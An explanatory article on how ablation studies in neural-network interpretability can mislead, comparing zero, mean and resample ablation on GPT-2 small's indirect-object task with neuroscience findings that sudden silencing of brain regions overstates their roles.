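# Choosing ablation methods for neural networks when the lesion itself disturbs the network

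## What does it mean to ablate part of a network?

Ablation is a way to find out what a part of an artificial neural network does. A researcher disables the part, runs the network again and looks at what changed. The method belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the branch of AI research that tries to explain a network's behavior by the computations inside it. If disabling a part impairs one behavior and leaves others intact, researchers often conclude that the part carries out that behavior, a claim known as localization. They do this largely for practical reasons, since knowing which parts of a model produce which behavior helps people monitor the model and predict where it will fail.

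A network is a long series of arithmetic operations, so disabling part of it requires replacing the numbers that part produces with other numbers. This matters because of how information travels through a language model.

### How a transformer passes information

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer takes in text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives a score, called a logit, to every token that might come next. The higher the logit, the more probable the token. Between input and output, the model holds a vector, a long list of numbers, for each token position. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues call this vector the residual stream in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021). It starts as an encoding of the token, and every layer adds its output to it. The vector has hundreds of entries in small models and can have tens of thousands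 in large ones.

Attention heads and MLP blocks are the parts that add to the stream. An attention head moves information between positions. It computes how much each earlier token should count for the current one, takes information from those positions and adds it to the stream at the current position. An MLP block (short for "multilayer perceptron", a simple type of neural network) transforms the information at one position at a time. Researchers say that heads and blocks "read" from the stream and "write" to it, meaning only that they take it as input and add their output to it.

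The heads of one layer run in parallel, and their outputs simply add up. GPT-2 small, an OpenAI model from 2019 that has become the fruit fly of this research, has 12 layers with 12 heads each, so the attention step in any one layer is

new stream = old stream + h₁ + h₂ + … + h₁₂

where each h is one head's output. The MLP block then adds its own term. Whatever enters the sum stays there for all later layers to read, unless some later part happens to write its negative.

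Units smaller than a head are also worth studying, because a head's output can carry several pieces of information at once. Each piece may lie along its own direction, meaning a fixed pattern of proportions among the numbers in the output vector. A single number measures how far the vector extends along a direction, and a researcher can overwrite that number without changing the rest of the vector. Neurons are small units too, but *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) points out that one neuron commonly helps represent many concepts. The word "component" covers neurons, directions, heads, MLP blocks and whole layers.

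### Why there is no neutral way to remove a component

Ablating the third head in the sum above looks easy because we only have to remove h₃, which takes one multiplication in software. For instance, *Domain-Specific Jargon in Large Language Models* (2026) multiplies each component's output by a gate set to 1 in a normal run and 0 in an ablated one, leaving the trained weights unchanged.

Removing a term is the same as setting it to zero, and the later layers still process the stream as before. Suppose a head writes about 5 along some direction on every ordinary prompt, and 6 when a name has occurred twice. A later MLP block, trained with that constant 5, may respond only to the excess above it. If so, 5 is the value that means "no repeated name" to this block, and zero is far below any value that occurred in training.

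In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) found that setting components to zero gave noisy results. They worried that later parts of the network might rely on a component's average output as if it were a built-in constant. The point is now widely accepted. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) calls zero "an arbitrary value to the model", and *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) says a transformer has "no null value" for a component's output.

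So a usable definition has to mention the replacement. To ablate a component is to replace its output during a run so that it no longer carries its normal information. The common replacements are these:

- Zero ablation writes zero.
- Mean ablation writes the component's average output over a stated set of inputs.
- Resample ablation writes the output that the component gives on another input, drawn at random.
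- Counterfactual ablation writes the output that it gives on a matched input, one that differs only in the feature under study.
- Optimal ablation, a proposal by Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, writes the constant that harms the model's performance least.

Any of them can leave the network in a state unlike those that ordinary inputs produce. Researchers call such a state off-distribution.

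### Measuring the damage

To see what an ablation has done, researchers need a task with a clear right answer. Studies in this literature repeatedly use indirect object identification, which Wang and colleagues introduced for GPT-2 small. A typical prompt is "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", and the next token should be "Mary". One can solve the task by finding the names, discarding the one that occurs twice, and outputting the other. The task suits ablation studies because, as *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) notes, the answer is a single token and the names, places and objects vary in controlled ways between prompts.

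Accuracy, the share of prompts that the model gets right, is the most obvious measure. Meyes, Lu and colleagues (2019), in *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks*, used it on a small network that recognized handwritten digits with 94.6% accuracy. Removing one unit from its first hidden layer lowered accuracy by 44.5 percentage points, and removing another lowered it by 1.4. Overall accuracy can, however, hide different effects on individual digits. Removing a third unit lowered overall accuracy by 25.4 points but made the network better at recognizing fives.

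Loss is a finer measure. Training reduces it, and for a language model it grows as the model gives less probability to the correct next token. Li and Janson compare the ablated model's output with the intact model's rather than with the correct answer, because they want to explain what the model does, including its mistakes.

For indirect object identification, most researchers use the logit difference, which is the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". GPT-2 small's average logit difference over 100,000 prompts is 3.56, which makes "Mary" about 35 times as probable as "John", because the ratio of two tokens' probabilities is the exponential of their logit difference. Even without ablation, the model's score depends on the measure. Wang and colleagues found that the model ranks the right name above the wrong one 99.3% of the time, while *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* reports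 an accuracy of 79.7%, presumably because there the right name has to be more probable than every other token, not just the wrong name.

Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, trust the logit difference most when measures disagree. Components add their outputs into the residual stream, so their effects on the logits roughly add up too. Effects on probabilities add up less well, because the same increase of 2 logits can raise a probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on where it started. Accuracy doesn't change until the combined effect crosses a threshold, and then the whole change is attributed to whichever component happened to push it across.

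The logit difference can rise because the right answer became more likely or because the wrong one became less likely. This is a problem for ablation because an intervention that merely scrambles a model will raise the logit difference if the model started out favoring the wrong name, by bringing the two names closer to equally likely. Heimersheim and Nanda therefore advise checking the two logits separately.

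### Necessary, sufficient, or both

Researchers use ablation to test whether a component is necessary for a behavior, by ablating only that component and checking whether the behavior disappears. They also use it to test whether a set of components is sufficient for the behavior, by ablating everything else and checking whether the behavior remains.

A set of components that a researcher proposes as responsible for a behavior, together with the connections between them, is a circuit. Its faithfulness is the amount of the behavior that remains when everything outside it is ablated. Wang and colleagues proposed a circuit of 26 attention heads for indirect object identification. Some of these heads detect that "John" has occurred before, others use that signal to steer attention away from "John", and a last group, the name mover heads, copies the remaining name to the output. With the other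 heads mean-ablated, the circuit's logit difference came within 0.46 of the full model's 3.56, a faithfulness of 87%. (They left the MLP blocks running throughout, so the result concerns attention heads only.)

A high score of this kind is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the effects of leaving out parts that help and parts that hinder can cancel out. Wang and colleagues also tried a cruder circuit that left out several groups of heads, including some that push against the correct answer. It came even closer to the full model, within 0.1, though further ablations more easily showed that it was incomplete. *Beyond Transfer Accuracy* (2026), which studies how to adapt language models to low-resource languages, similarly cautions that its own keep-only scores under zero ablation may partly reflect the removal of heads that were interfering.

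Ablating components one at a time can fail to show that they are necessary as a group. In GPT-2 small, ablating any single MLP block except the first left the model good at the task, but ablating all the MLP blocks after the first made it unable to do the task at all. A researcher who ablated only one block at a time would have concluded that the later blocks hardly matter.

The choice of replacement value also affects the two tests differently. *Through the Looking Glass* ran both with zero, mean and resampled values. When the researchers ablated the components their method had identified as necessary, the three results agreed to within seven points. When they kept only the circuit and replaced everything else, the prediction survived in 33% of cases with zeros and in 3% with resampled values. A keep-only test overwrites most of the network, so most of the input to the remaining components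 comes from replacement values.

### Noising and denoising

A more controlled version of these tests uses two prompts. The normal prompt is the sentence about Mary and John. The corrupted prompt is the same sentence with three unrelated names, "When Alice and Bob went to the store, Charlie gave a drink to", so that no name occurs twice and there is no single right answer.

In noising, the researcher runs the model on the corrupted prompt and saves one component's output. The researcher then runs the normal prompt, replaces that component's output with the saved value, and checks whether the model stops preferring "Mary" over "John". If it does, the component was necessary. Resample and counterfactual ablation are both forms of noising. In denoising, the researcher saves the component's output from the normal run, puts it into the corrupted run, and checks whether the preference for "Mary"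 returns. If it does, the saved value was sufficient to restore the behavior.

The corrupted prompt determines what the experiment can find. Heimersheim and Nanda give the example of "The Colosseum is in", which a model should complete with "Rome". Substituting values from "The Louvre is in" reveals the components that process the landmark. Substituting values from an Italian translation reveals where the model tracks the language, but may entirely miss the components that recall the fact, since the model must recall it for both prompts.

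Noising and denoising can identify different components. Suppose a behavior needs both component A and component B. Noising either one breaks the behavior, so noising finds both. Denoising either one alone restores nothing because the other is still corrupted, so a researcher who relied on denoising would miss them. Now suppose that either A or B is enough. Noising A changes nothing because B still produces the behavior, whereas denoising A restores it. Both arrangements occur in real transformers. As an example of the second, Wang and colleagues found spare name mover heads that take over when the regular ones are ablated.

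Showing that a component is sufficient is also a weaker result in a denoising experiment than in a keep-only test, because the component's output in the normal run already contains the results of earlier computation. Heimersheim and Nanda imagine a model that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize" using an early head, which copies "Nobel" one position along, and a later neuron, which responds to the two words together. Restoring the neuron's output is enough to bring "Prize" back, but the experiment does not reveal the head that the neuron needed to produce that output. He, Achterberg and colleagues (2024) add that a successful swap does not prove the component necessary, since the model might produce the same behavior by other means.

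### A method borrowed from brain research

The reasoning behind ablation predates artificial neural networks. Neuroscientists study what people and animals can no longer do after damage to a brain region, and if a lesion produces a deficit, they take the region to be involved in the missing behavior. Geiger and colleagues present ablation as the counterpart of these studies. Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models Part II*, call ablation the simplest kind of intervention on a neural network, whether artificial or biological.

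In the 1980s, researchers disabled random units in artificial networks to show that, as in the brain, performance declined gradually with damage instead of collapsing. Later researchers targeted particular parts. Meyes and colleagues explicitly borrowed the method from neuroscience, reasoning that the field had decades of practice with systems too large to understand piece by piece. Researchers still use terms from neuroscience. *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models* (2026) damages a language model by setting some of its weights to zero and calls the results aphasias, after the language disorders that follow brain injury.

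Neuroscientists can destroy a brain region permanently or silence it temporarily, and the two methods do not always produce the same result. Millière and Buckner raise a doubt that applies to both brains and artificial networks. When many units jointly represent each concept, damage in one place affects how activity interacts across the whole system, which makes it hard to tell what the damaged part was doing.

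### Two ways for performance to drop

Li and Janson make that doubt precise by distinguishing two ways that ablating a component can harm a model. In deletion, later layers lose information they needed about the particular input, which is the effect a researcher wants to measure. In what they call spoofing, the replacement output does harm by introducing false information. Suppose a name mover head would have written "Mary", but its output is overwritten with the one it gives on a prompt about Alice. The ablation then both deletes the information "Mary" and inserts the false information "Alice".

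Alternatively, the inserted value may not fit any input. It may contradict what the other heads have written about the same sentence, so that later layers have to process a combination that never arose in training. Their output may then be poor for reasons unrelated to the ablated head's job. A fall in the logit difference from 3.56 to 1 doesn't show whether the model has lost the name or the replacement has disrupted the later layers.

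## Does suddenly silencing a brain region overstate what it does?

Neuroscientists can partly separate these two kinds of damage by comparing acute inactivation with chronic lesions. In acute inactivation, they silence a brain region suddenly and reversibly, with a drug, light or cooling, and test the animal soon afterwards. In a chronic lesion, they destroy the region permanently and test the animal days or weeks later. Acute inactivation nearly always causes the larger deficit. The usual explanation is that an animal with a lesion has had time to compensate, by finding another way to do the task or by using different parts of the brain. On this view, lesions understate a region's importance, and sudden silencing measures it more accurately.

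Otchy, Wolff and colleagues (2015), in *Acute off-target effects of neural circuit manipulations*, tested a different explanation, that suddenly losing one region disturbs other regions and this disturbance makes the behavior fail. If so, the deficit should fade as the other regions recover, even if the animal relearns nothing.

Testing this requires a behavior that an animal can't practice by accident. A rat recovering from surgery retrains its everyday movements just by walking and looking around, but it can practice pressing a lever in a particular rhythm only when experimenters give it the lever. Otchy and colleagues therefore studied a lever-pressing routine in rats and the courtship song of zebra finches. In each species, they silenced a region that earlier lesion studies had found unnecessary for the skill.

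### Rats that keep a skill without motor cortex

The rat experiment built on a result from the same laboratory that was surprising because most neuroscientists thought that motor cortex, an area in the outer layer of the brain, both acquires and carries out learned movements. Kawai, Markman and colleagues (2015), in *Motor Cortex Is Required for Learning but Not for Executing*, trained rats to press a lever twice, 700 milliseconds apart, for a drink of water. Early in training, a wide range of intervals earned the water, and the researchers gradually narrowed that range. Training took each rat 10,000 to 15,000 trials, according to Harvard Gazette's *Creatures of habit* (2015). Each rat developed its own movements to fill the time between presses, such as scratching the wall, and repeated them with great precision.

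These odd habits help show whether a rat kept its old routine after brain damage or had to relearn the task. A rat that relearned it would probably end up with a different routine. Kawai and colleagues destroyed the motor cortex of trained rats, and each rat used its old routine on the first day back.

Rats that lost motor cortex before training never learned such a routine. They pressed the lever much like the others at first, but their movements stayed variable through months of practice. Lecture slides by Olveczky (2015), who led the work, give the group sizes as 15 intact rats and 11 with lesions. Kawai and colleagues concluded that motor cortex "tutors" regions beneath the cortex, and that these regions can run the routine alone once they have learned it.

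Later work from the same laboratory supports this account. Wolff, Ko and Ölveczky (2022), in *Distinct roles for motor cortical and thalamic inputs to striatum*, silenced two inputs to the striatum, a subcortical region involved in movement. The rats needed the input from motor cortex to learn the task, but silencing it afterwards had no effect. Silencing the input from the thalamus, another subcortical region, disrupted the learned routine and kept the rats from relearning it.

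Motor cortex still matters for other kinds of movement. Kawai (2014), in *The role of motor cortex in the acquisition and production*, found that lesions impaired rats trained to make precise joystick movements. Mizes, Lindsey and colleagues (2024), in *The role of motor cortex in motor sequence execution*, conclude that its role in producing a sequence depends on how much flexibility the task demands. The lesion result is clear for skills like the lever routine, a highly practiced sequence that requires little dexterity.

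### The same skill after sudden silencing

Otchy and colleagues trained ten more rats on the lever task. In five of them, they injected the motor cortex opposite the preferred paw with muscimol, a drug that quiets neurons by activating receptors for an inhibitory transmitter. A trial counted as successful if the interval between presses came within 20% of the target. Under muscimol, the share of successful trials dropped sharply and the paws no longer followed their usual paths. Saline injections on alternate days made no detectable difference, so the anesthesia and the needle did not cause these changes. The researchers stopped each muscimol session after ten minutes to keep the rats from adapting.

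The drug reached less tissue than the lesions had destroyed. The lesions covered more than 23 cubic millimeters, while in earlier studies ten times the volume of a more dilute muscimol solution had affected about 4 to 14 cubic millimeters. Silencing a small area on one side of the brain had therefore done more harm than destroying a larger area on both sides.

One rat received both treatments. The standard dose impaired it so badly that it completed very few successful trials, so the researchers diluted the drug to a twenty-fifth of the usual concentration, which still disrupted the skill. They later destroyed its motor cortex, and in its first session back, ten days after the surgery, the rat performed the routine as before.

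This rat provides the cleanest comparison in the rat experiment. For the group comparison, Otchy and colleagues used data from Kawai's lesioned rats in their second week of retraining, after they had resumed practice. The claim that rats recover without practice therefore depends on the first-day results from Kawai's rats and this one.

In the other five rats, the researchers used optogenetics, in which a virus delivered a protein that made motor cortex neurons respond to light. An LED fixed to the skull switched on when the rat first pressed the lever. One second of light disrupted the rest of the routine, and a 50-millisecond flash, tested in three rats, disrupted it less. Neither caused visible movement in a resting rat. The light added activity, whereas muscimol had removed it, so this intervention is closer to what Li and Janson call spoofing than to deletion. Both muscimol and the light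 disrupted a skill that rats can perform without motor cortex.

### Silencing an input to the song system

Otchy and colleagues couldn't trace the disturbance further in rats, because nobody had yet mapped the circuits that run the lever routine. The zebra finch's song system is much better understood. An adult male repeats a learned sequence of syllables, and a brain region called HVC is thought to generate the song's timing. A small cluster of neurons called Nif sends HVC excitatory input, which makes HVC's neurons more likely to fire.

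The researchers first destroyed Nif on both sides of the brain in five birds. The birds stopped singing after surgery, as birds usually do, and when they resumed two days later, their songs closely resembled the originals. The researchers compared the distribution of syllable lengths and of how noisy or pure the syllables sounded before and after the lesion, and found no significant difference on any day they tested.

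Next they injected muscimol into Nif on both sides of the brain in five other birds. These birds typically sang within 20 minutes, but their songs had become variable and unstructured, like those of a young bird just starting to learn. Their syllable lengths resembled those of birds that had lost HVC. This result alone might well suggest that Nif stores part of the song.

Another possible explanation was that the drug had leaked into HVC. To check, the researchers injected the same dose 300 to 500 micrometers above Nif, closer to HVC, and the song did not change. They also injected a third of the dose into Nif in two birds, and the song broke down just as badly within minutes. If leakage were the cause, the injection nearer HVC should have disrupted the song more and the smaller dose less.

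An earlier study reported that reversibly silencing Nif had no obvious effect on adult song. Otchy and colleagues consider that result tentative because it is unclear how much of the drug the birds received. In their experiment, every muscimol injection into Nif severely degraded the song.

The timing of the recovery is evidence against relearning. The birds with lesions on both sides did not sing until their song was back, so they had no chance to rebuild it by trial and error. The rats likewise had no access to the lever for 5 to 10 days after surgery. In both species, the animals recovered their own individual versions of the skill.

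### What happens in HVC

Because birds fall silent after surgery, an ordinary lesion experiment misses the first two days, when the recovery should be taking place. The team therefore implanted electrodes in 11 birds and waited for normal singing to return. To destroy Nif on one side, they passed an electric current through it while each bird was awake and moving freely, and they recorded from HVC on the same side throughout. Only 4 of the 11 birds lost more than 80% of the targeted Nif, and most of the findings come from those four.

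HVC's spontaneous activity (its firing when the bird is not singing) fell dramatically as soon as Nif was gone, then recovered with a time constant of about 3.4 hours. If the recovery is roughly exponential, 37% of the initial shortfall remains after 3.4 hours and about 3% after 12 hours.

The birds started singing again after a little over an hour on average. Some of their first songs did not resemble the old ones, although the songs were less disrupted than under muscimol, probably because the other side of the brain still had its Nif. Even when a song was recognizable, the accompanying pattern of HVC activity was strikingly different from before. By the second day, the song had reliably returned to its old form. By the third, the activity pattern differed from the original no more than such recordings normally drift over a few days.

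The current might have harmed HVC directly. If that explained the disruption, birds that kept most of Nif should have shown it too. Instead, across all 11 birds, including the seven whose lesions failed, HVC's activity changed more when the current had destroyed more of Nif. The correlation between the size of the lesion and the similarity of HVC's activity to its old pattern was −0.91.

These birds sang while they recovered, so the recordings alone can't rule out practice as the cause. However, the pattern of activity recovered mainly overnight, between the last song of one day and the first of the next. Only the overall strength of the activity rose mainly during the day. Together with the birds that recovered without singing, this makes relearning an unlikely explanation.

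### A model of the recovery

Otchy and colleagues suspected that HVC recovers through homeostasis, the tendency of neurons to keep their activity near a usual level. A neuron that loses some of its input becomes easier to excite. To see whether this could restore a song, they simulated HVC as a chain of 1,200 neurons in 80 groups of 15. Each group sets off the next, like a row of dominoes, and the song is complete when the activity reaches the last group. The voltage V of each neuron follows the equation

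C dV/dt = −g(V − V₀) + I_chain + I_Nif + noise

C is the neuron's capacity to store charge, and g is the rate at which charge leaks out. The leak pulls the voltage back toward V₀, which is −60 millivolts. I_chain is the input from the previous group, and I_Nif is the input from Nif, which varies during the song and differs from neuron to neuron. The neuron fires when its voltage reaches a threshold of −50 millivolts.

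With the published values, dividing the average Nif input by g gives about 1 millivolt, a tenth of the distance between −60 millivolts and the threshold. Nif alone can't make a neuron fire, but it brings every neuron a little closer to firing, and the chain depends on this input. When the researchers removed Nif from the simulation, many neurons failed to reach the threshold, and activity traveled more slowly along the chain and often died out before the end.

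They then added a simple rule. After each simulated song, any neuron that had not fired lowered its threshold by one microvolt, and any neuron that had fired too much raised its threshold by the same amount. Over thousands of simulated songs, the chain became reliable again. The rule ignores how the song sounded, so the recovery involves no learning from mistakes. The neurons also never regain Nif's varying signal. They only make up for the general level of excitation, much as the later layers of a transformer might need only a head's average output.

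The model predicted that birds would break off their songs early and sing more slowly after a lesion, and both happened. After lesions on one side, more songs ended early on the first day, and the tempo stayed slow for four days. After lesions on both sides, the tempo was significantly slower throughout the seven days of measurement. Recovery was therefore not quite complete, even though the syllables were back within two days.

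The simulation shows only that homeostasis could produce a recovery like this one. Otchy and colleagues chose the model's parameters to approximate their experimental results. They also tried two other rules, reducing the leak and strengthening the connections between neurons, which worked about as well as changing the threshold. Their electrodes picked up the combined activity of many neurons, so the recordings can't show which of these changes occurred in the birds, and the team does not exclude other mechanisms.

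A bird's song can also recover when HVC's activity does not return to normal. In *Recovery of a learned behavior despite partial restoration of neuronal dynamics*, researchers permanently muted a large share of the inhibitory neurons within HVC. The song degraded and then came back over about two months, although activity in HVC remained abnormal. The experiment damaged HVC itself rather than one of its inputs, so it doesn't contradict the homeostatic account of Nif lesions. But it shows that song can recover by means other than the simple homeostasis in the model.

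### Diaschisis

The idea that damage to one part of the brain can disable another is more than a century old. Carrera and Tononi (2014), in *Diaschisis*, trace it to a dispute at the French Society of Biology. Jean-Martin Charcot argued that each function has its own place in the brain, while Charles-Édouard Brown-Séquard suggested that part of the deficit after a lesion comes from its effects on distant areas. In 1914 Constantin von Monakow fully defined such effects under the name diaschisis. In his definition, a local lesion interrupts the connections to a distant region, which then loses excitability, and the symptoms diminish with time.

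HVC after the loss of Nif fits this description closely. The same process may contribute to recovery from stroke. Páscoa dos Santos and Verschure (2022), in *Excitatory-Inhibitory Homeostasis and Diaschisis*, point out that nearly all long-range connections in the human cortex are excitatory, so a stroke deprives distant areas of excitation. They propose that those areas respond by adjusting their own connections until excitation and inhibition balance again. They cite a study in which the availability of receptors for an inhibitory transmitter fell over the months after a stroke, and patients with larger decreases recovered more movement.

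Neurologists have nonetheless had mixed views of diaschisis, because a change in a distant region often seems to make no difference to the patient. For example, after damage to one side of the cortex, metabolism and blood flow commonly fall in the opposite side of the cerebellum, but Carrera and Tononi report that nobody has tied this drop to definite symptoms. Early imaging studies also did not find that patients improved as the distant changes faded. Carrera and Tononi therefore reserve the term for distant changes that the injury causes directly, that correlate with behavior, and that tend to return to normal.

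The bird experiment comes closer to meeting all these conditions than most clinical studies can. The researchers caused the lesion themselves, recorded the distant region before and after it, and could track the song and HVC activity as both recovered. Tononi, who was not involved in the experiment, told Williams in *Complications of Brain Manipulations* that one could have suspected that acute manipulations had such distant effects, but that nobody had shown them so explicitly.

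### Permissive and instructive roles

Silencing Nif ruins an adult bird's song, so the song depends on Nif in some way. To describe how, Otchy and colleagues adopted a distinction from genetics between permissive and instructive roles. A region is permissive for a behavior if the behavior requires its activity at the time but gets no essential information from it, and instructive if it contributes essential information or computation that the system could not otherwise obtain. Quintana, Bounds and colleagues (2025), in *Dissociating instructive from permissive roles of brain circuits*, explain that a permissive region may only supply steady excitation or inhibition that sets another region's sensitivity.

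By these definitions, Nif is permissive for adult song. HVC depends on Nif's input from moment to moment, but the bird's knowledge of its song must lie elsewhere, because a bird without Nif sings the same syllables. Motor cortex is also permissive for performing the lever routine. A region can have a different role in another behavior. Motor cortex appears to be instructive when a rat first learns the routine. Nif also appears to be instructive when a young bird learns to imitate a song, because it helps prepare HVC with what the bird hears.

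Acute inactivation can't distinguish the two roles, because the behavior fails either way. Distinguishing them requires testing again after the rest of the system has had time to adjust, which a language model with fixed weights never does. If the behavior returns without practice, as it did here, the region was probably permissive. The inference is weaker where an animal might have switched to a backup, as Quintana and colleagues believe mice do when they lose the use of their primary visual cortex. The definitions also fit such cases poorly. A region that normally performs the function but has a substitute is not strictly instructive, since the information is available elsewhere, but calling it permissive would also be wrong.

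Otchy and colleagues deliberately chose regions that animals can do without, so their results show that sudden silencing can greatly overstate a region's role, but not how often it does. The evidence for the mechanism is also stronger in birds, where it includes recordings from the disturbed region, than in rats, where the mechanism is inferred from behavior. *Cortex commands the performance of skilled movement* reports that silencing cortex blocks skilled reaching in mice, and suggests that differences between the tasks may explain why Kawai's rats did so well without it.

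## When does a permanent brain lesion mislead instead?

An animal may perform normally after losing a brain region because it never used that region for the task, or because another region has taken over. In Kawai's rats, a takeover was unlikely because each rat still had its own odd habits on its first day back. Most lesion studies lack comparable evidence, and Bell and Bultitude (2018) point out in *Methods matter* that reorganization after an injury can hide what a region normally does.

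### Two routes to one eye movement

Monkeys look around in quick jumps called saccades, often two or three per second. The frontal eye field in the cortex and the superior colliculus in the midbrain both help trigger them. Each has its own direct connection to the brainstem circuits that move the eyes, and electrically stimulating either one makes the eyes jump.

*Effects of frontal eye field and superior colliculus ablations on eye movements* (Schiller, True and Conway, 1979) found that monkeys that lost one of these pathways had only subtle deficits, but monkeys that lost both could no longer control their saccades. MIT's *The Neural Control of Visually Guided Eye Movements* describes one of the tests, in which monkeys picked pieces of apple out of slots in a board while the researchers tracked their gaze. After the double lesion, the monkeys made practically no eye movements toward the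 apple, although they still found the pieces by hand and ate them. According to *Saccade-related activity in the prefrontal cortex*, the deficits after the double lesion showed little recovery over time, whereas those after losing the frontal eye field alone were temporary.

A researcher who made only the single lesions would have concluded that neither region matters much for saccades. The backup name mover heads in GPT-2 small can lead to the same mistake.

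Temporary inactivation makes both regions look more important than permanent lesions do. Wurtz (2015), in *Using perturbations to identify the brain circuits underlying active vision*, recalls that early lesions of the colliculus did little except delay saccades. This was surprising because neurons there fire just before saccades and form an orderly map of where the eyes will go. When Hikosaka and Wurtz later injected the colliculus with muscimol, saccades also became slower and missed their targets, especially remembered ones. Wurtz attributes the difference to the timing of the tests, which began within minutes of the muscimol injections but days after the lesions. *Dynamic control of eye-head gaze shifts by a spiking neural network model* reports that after large injections on both sides, a monkey could no longer make any saccades to visual targets.

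Silencing the eye field also clearly impairs eye movements. Injecting it with lidocaine, a local anesthetic, severely disrupted saccades to remembered locations and briefly flashed targets (Sommer, 1995). Cooling it slowed monkeys' reactions when they had to wait before looking, according to *A Causal Role for the Cortical Frontal Eye Fields in Microsaccade Deployment*.

It is hard to say whether the frontal eye field or the superior colliculus matters more for attention, because they differ in size and shape and the same dose may silence one more fully than the other. Bollimunta, Bogadhi and Krauzlis (2018), in *Comparing frontal eye field and superior colliculus contributions to covert spatial attention*, therefore gauged the strength of each inactivation by how much it changed a monkey's saccades. They then tested attention in a task that the monkeys did without moving their eyes. Silencing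 either region could impair attention, but silencing the colliculus did so at saccade changes half as large.

Bell and Bultitude describe an experiment that tested whether the two routes work independently. Researchers numbed the colliculus with lidocaine and then stimulated the eye field. If the eye field had a fully working route of its own, the eyes should have jumped as usual. Instead, they didn't move in about half of the cases and landed erratically in the rest. Bell and Bultitude conclude that one region can replace the other, but only after a delay. Another explanation, suggested by Otchy's findings, is that suddenly losing the colliculus disrupts brainstem circuits that the eye field also needs. Wurtz points out that lidocaine also blocks nerve fibers that merely pass through the injected area. The eye field evidently can't replace the colliculus at once, but the experiment doesn't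 show why.

### Finding the replacement

A second lesion can sometimes identify the region that took over. Mohler and Wurtz removed part of monkeys' primary visual cortex, which left them blind in part of the visual field. Within a month they could again detect spots of light there and look at them. Damage to the superior colliculus alone caused no such blindness. After damage to both regions, however, the monkeys stayed blind where the affected parts of the visual field overlapped, for as long as the experiments ran (4 to 15 weeks). The colliculus had therefore been supporting the recovery.

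The search for what compensates for a lesion can also fail. In *A robust role for motor cortex*, Lopes, Nogueira and colleagues (2023) recount how Charles Sherrington and coworkers removed the area of motor cortex that controls a monkey's arm or leg. The monkeys regained most of their skills, including peeling bananas. Sherrington's team then removed neighboring areas and the motor cortex on the other side, but this caused no new impairment in the recovered limb, and they never found what had taken over. When later researchers made smaller lesions, the surrounding cortex did seem to have taken over, because removing it brought the impairment back.

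Sometimes the animal has recovered less than it seems. In *The effects of frontal eye field and dorsomedial frontal cortex lesions*, Schiller and Chou (1998) gave monkeys without frontal eye fields a harder task, in which two or more targets appeared at slightly different times. On this task, the monkeys had large and long-lasting deficits. Lopes and colleagues found that rats without motor cortex crossed a familiar obstacle course as well as other rats by many measures, but coped badly when an obstacle unexpectedly collapsed. A highly practiced routine like Kawai's lever task would not reveal such a deficit.

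### Lesions that exaggerate

Permanent lesions can also make a region look more important than it is. After surgeons removed the orbitofrontal cortex (the underside of the frontal lobe) by suction, monkeys were bad at learning that a reward had moved from one object to another. Monkeys that lost the same neurons to an injected toxin, which spares passing nerve fibers, did not have this deficit. A small suction lesion aimed at the fibers then reproduced it. Bell and Bultitude conclude that the deficit came from cutting these fibers, which serve other parts of the frontal lobe.

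In other cases the lesion upsets a balance between regions. A cat that loses the visual areas on one side of the brain stops turning toward things on the opposite side. Wurtz describes the classic finding that destroying the colliculus on the undamaged side restores the response. The remaining brain could produce the behavior all along, so even a lasting deficit doesn't prove that the missing region had been producing it.

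### Time and completeness in auditory cortex

In hearing experiments, the size of the deficit depends on when researchers test the animal and how thoroughly they silence the region. In *What can we learn from inactivation studies?*, Slonina, Poole and Bizley (2022) compared results for auditory cortex, the part of the cortex that processes sound. Deficits are usually worst soon after the damage and then shrink. In simple tasks, such as telling two pitches apart, severe deficits appeared only for a limited time after a lesion, or when reversible silencing had probably reached all of auditory cortex.

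Rodents with permanent lesions had little or no trouble telling pitches apart. Muscimol injected at four sites mildly impaired this ability in one experiment, and muscimol spread over the surface of the cortex severely impaired it in another. By contrast, both permanent lesions and cooling severely impair the ability to locate a sound, at least in cats and ferrets, so neither sudden disturbance nor damage from surgery is a likely explanation for that impairment.

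If silencing is incomplete, the part of the region that still works may be enough for the task, which makes the region look unimportant. The remaining activity can also harm performance, because other regions may keep treating it as a real signal when it carries no information about the sound. This makes the region look more important than it is. Slonina and colleagues take this idea partly from Wolff and Ölveczky's *The promise and perils of causal circuit manipulations* (2018). It closely resembles what Li and Janson call spoofing.

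Quintana and colleagues cite another experiment that fits this idea. Mice that lost auditory cortex could tell tones apart again within hours, while mice whose auditory cortex was continuously silenced optogenetically did not recover in that time. Quintana and colleagues suggest that lesions may trigger compensation that silencing does not, although leftover activity might explain the difference instead.

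### A recovery that took two months

The zebra finches took far longer to compensate after researchers muted their inhibitory HVC neurons. A virus made these neurons produce part of the tetanus toxin, which stops a neuron from passing signals on. The birds sang normally for a day or two, but by day 10 their songs did not resemble the originals. The old songs began to return after 40 to 70 days, and by about day 70 the birds' singing was again highly similar to the originals. A researcher would have called these neurons essential after testing the birds on day 20, but might have called them unnecessary after testing on day 80.

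At first the neurons in HVC fired more than in untreated birds. By day 20 they fired less, and they still did on day 70, when the song was back. The researchers recorded from birds resting in the dark, because the damaged songs varied too much to match with brain activity. The recordings therefore don't show how HVC fires during a recovered song. Some other measures returned to normal, such as the rate of large voltage swings at night.

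The researchers also checked whether the birds were relearning their songs as young birds do. In three adults, they first destroyed LMAN, a region that young birds need for learning to sing, and then muted the HVC neurons. The songs broke down and recovered as before. The researchers think HVC itself reorganized into a new state that produces the old song.

### Replies to the off-target argument

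Neuroscientists who commented on Otchy's experiments mostly accepted the results but disagreed about how widely they apply. Karl Deisseroth, a pioneer of optogenetics, told Scientific American's *Brain Manipulation Studies May Produce Spurious Links to Behavior* that the mismatch between temporary and permanent manipulations did not surprise him. He said the brain works on several timescales, so any one manipulation may show only part of how it works. On this view, the collapse of a bird's song under muscimol and its return after a lesion are both valid findings about Nif. Richard Mooney, who studies songbirds, urged particular care when researchers use brief silencing to map circuits that nobody has studied before.

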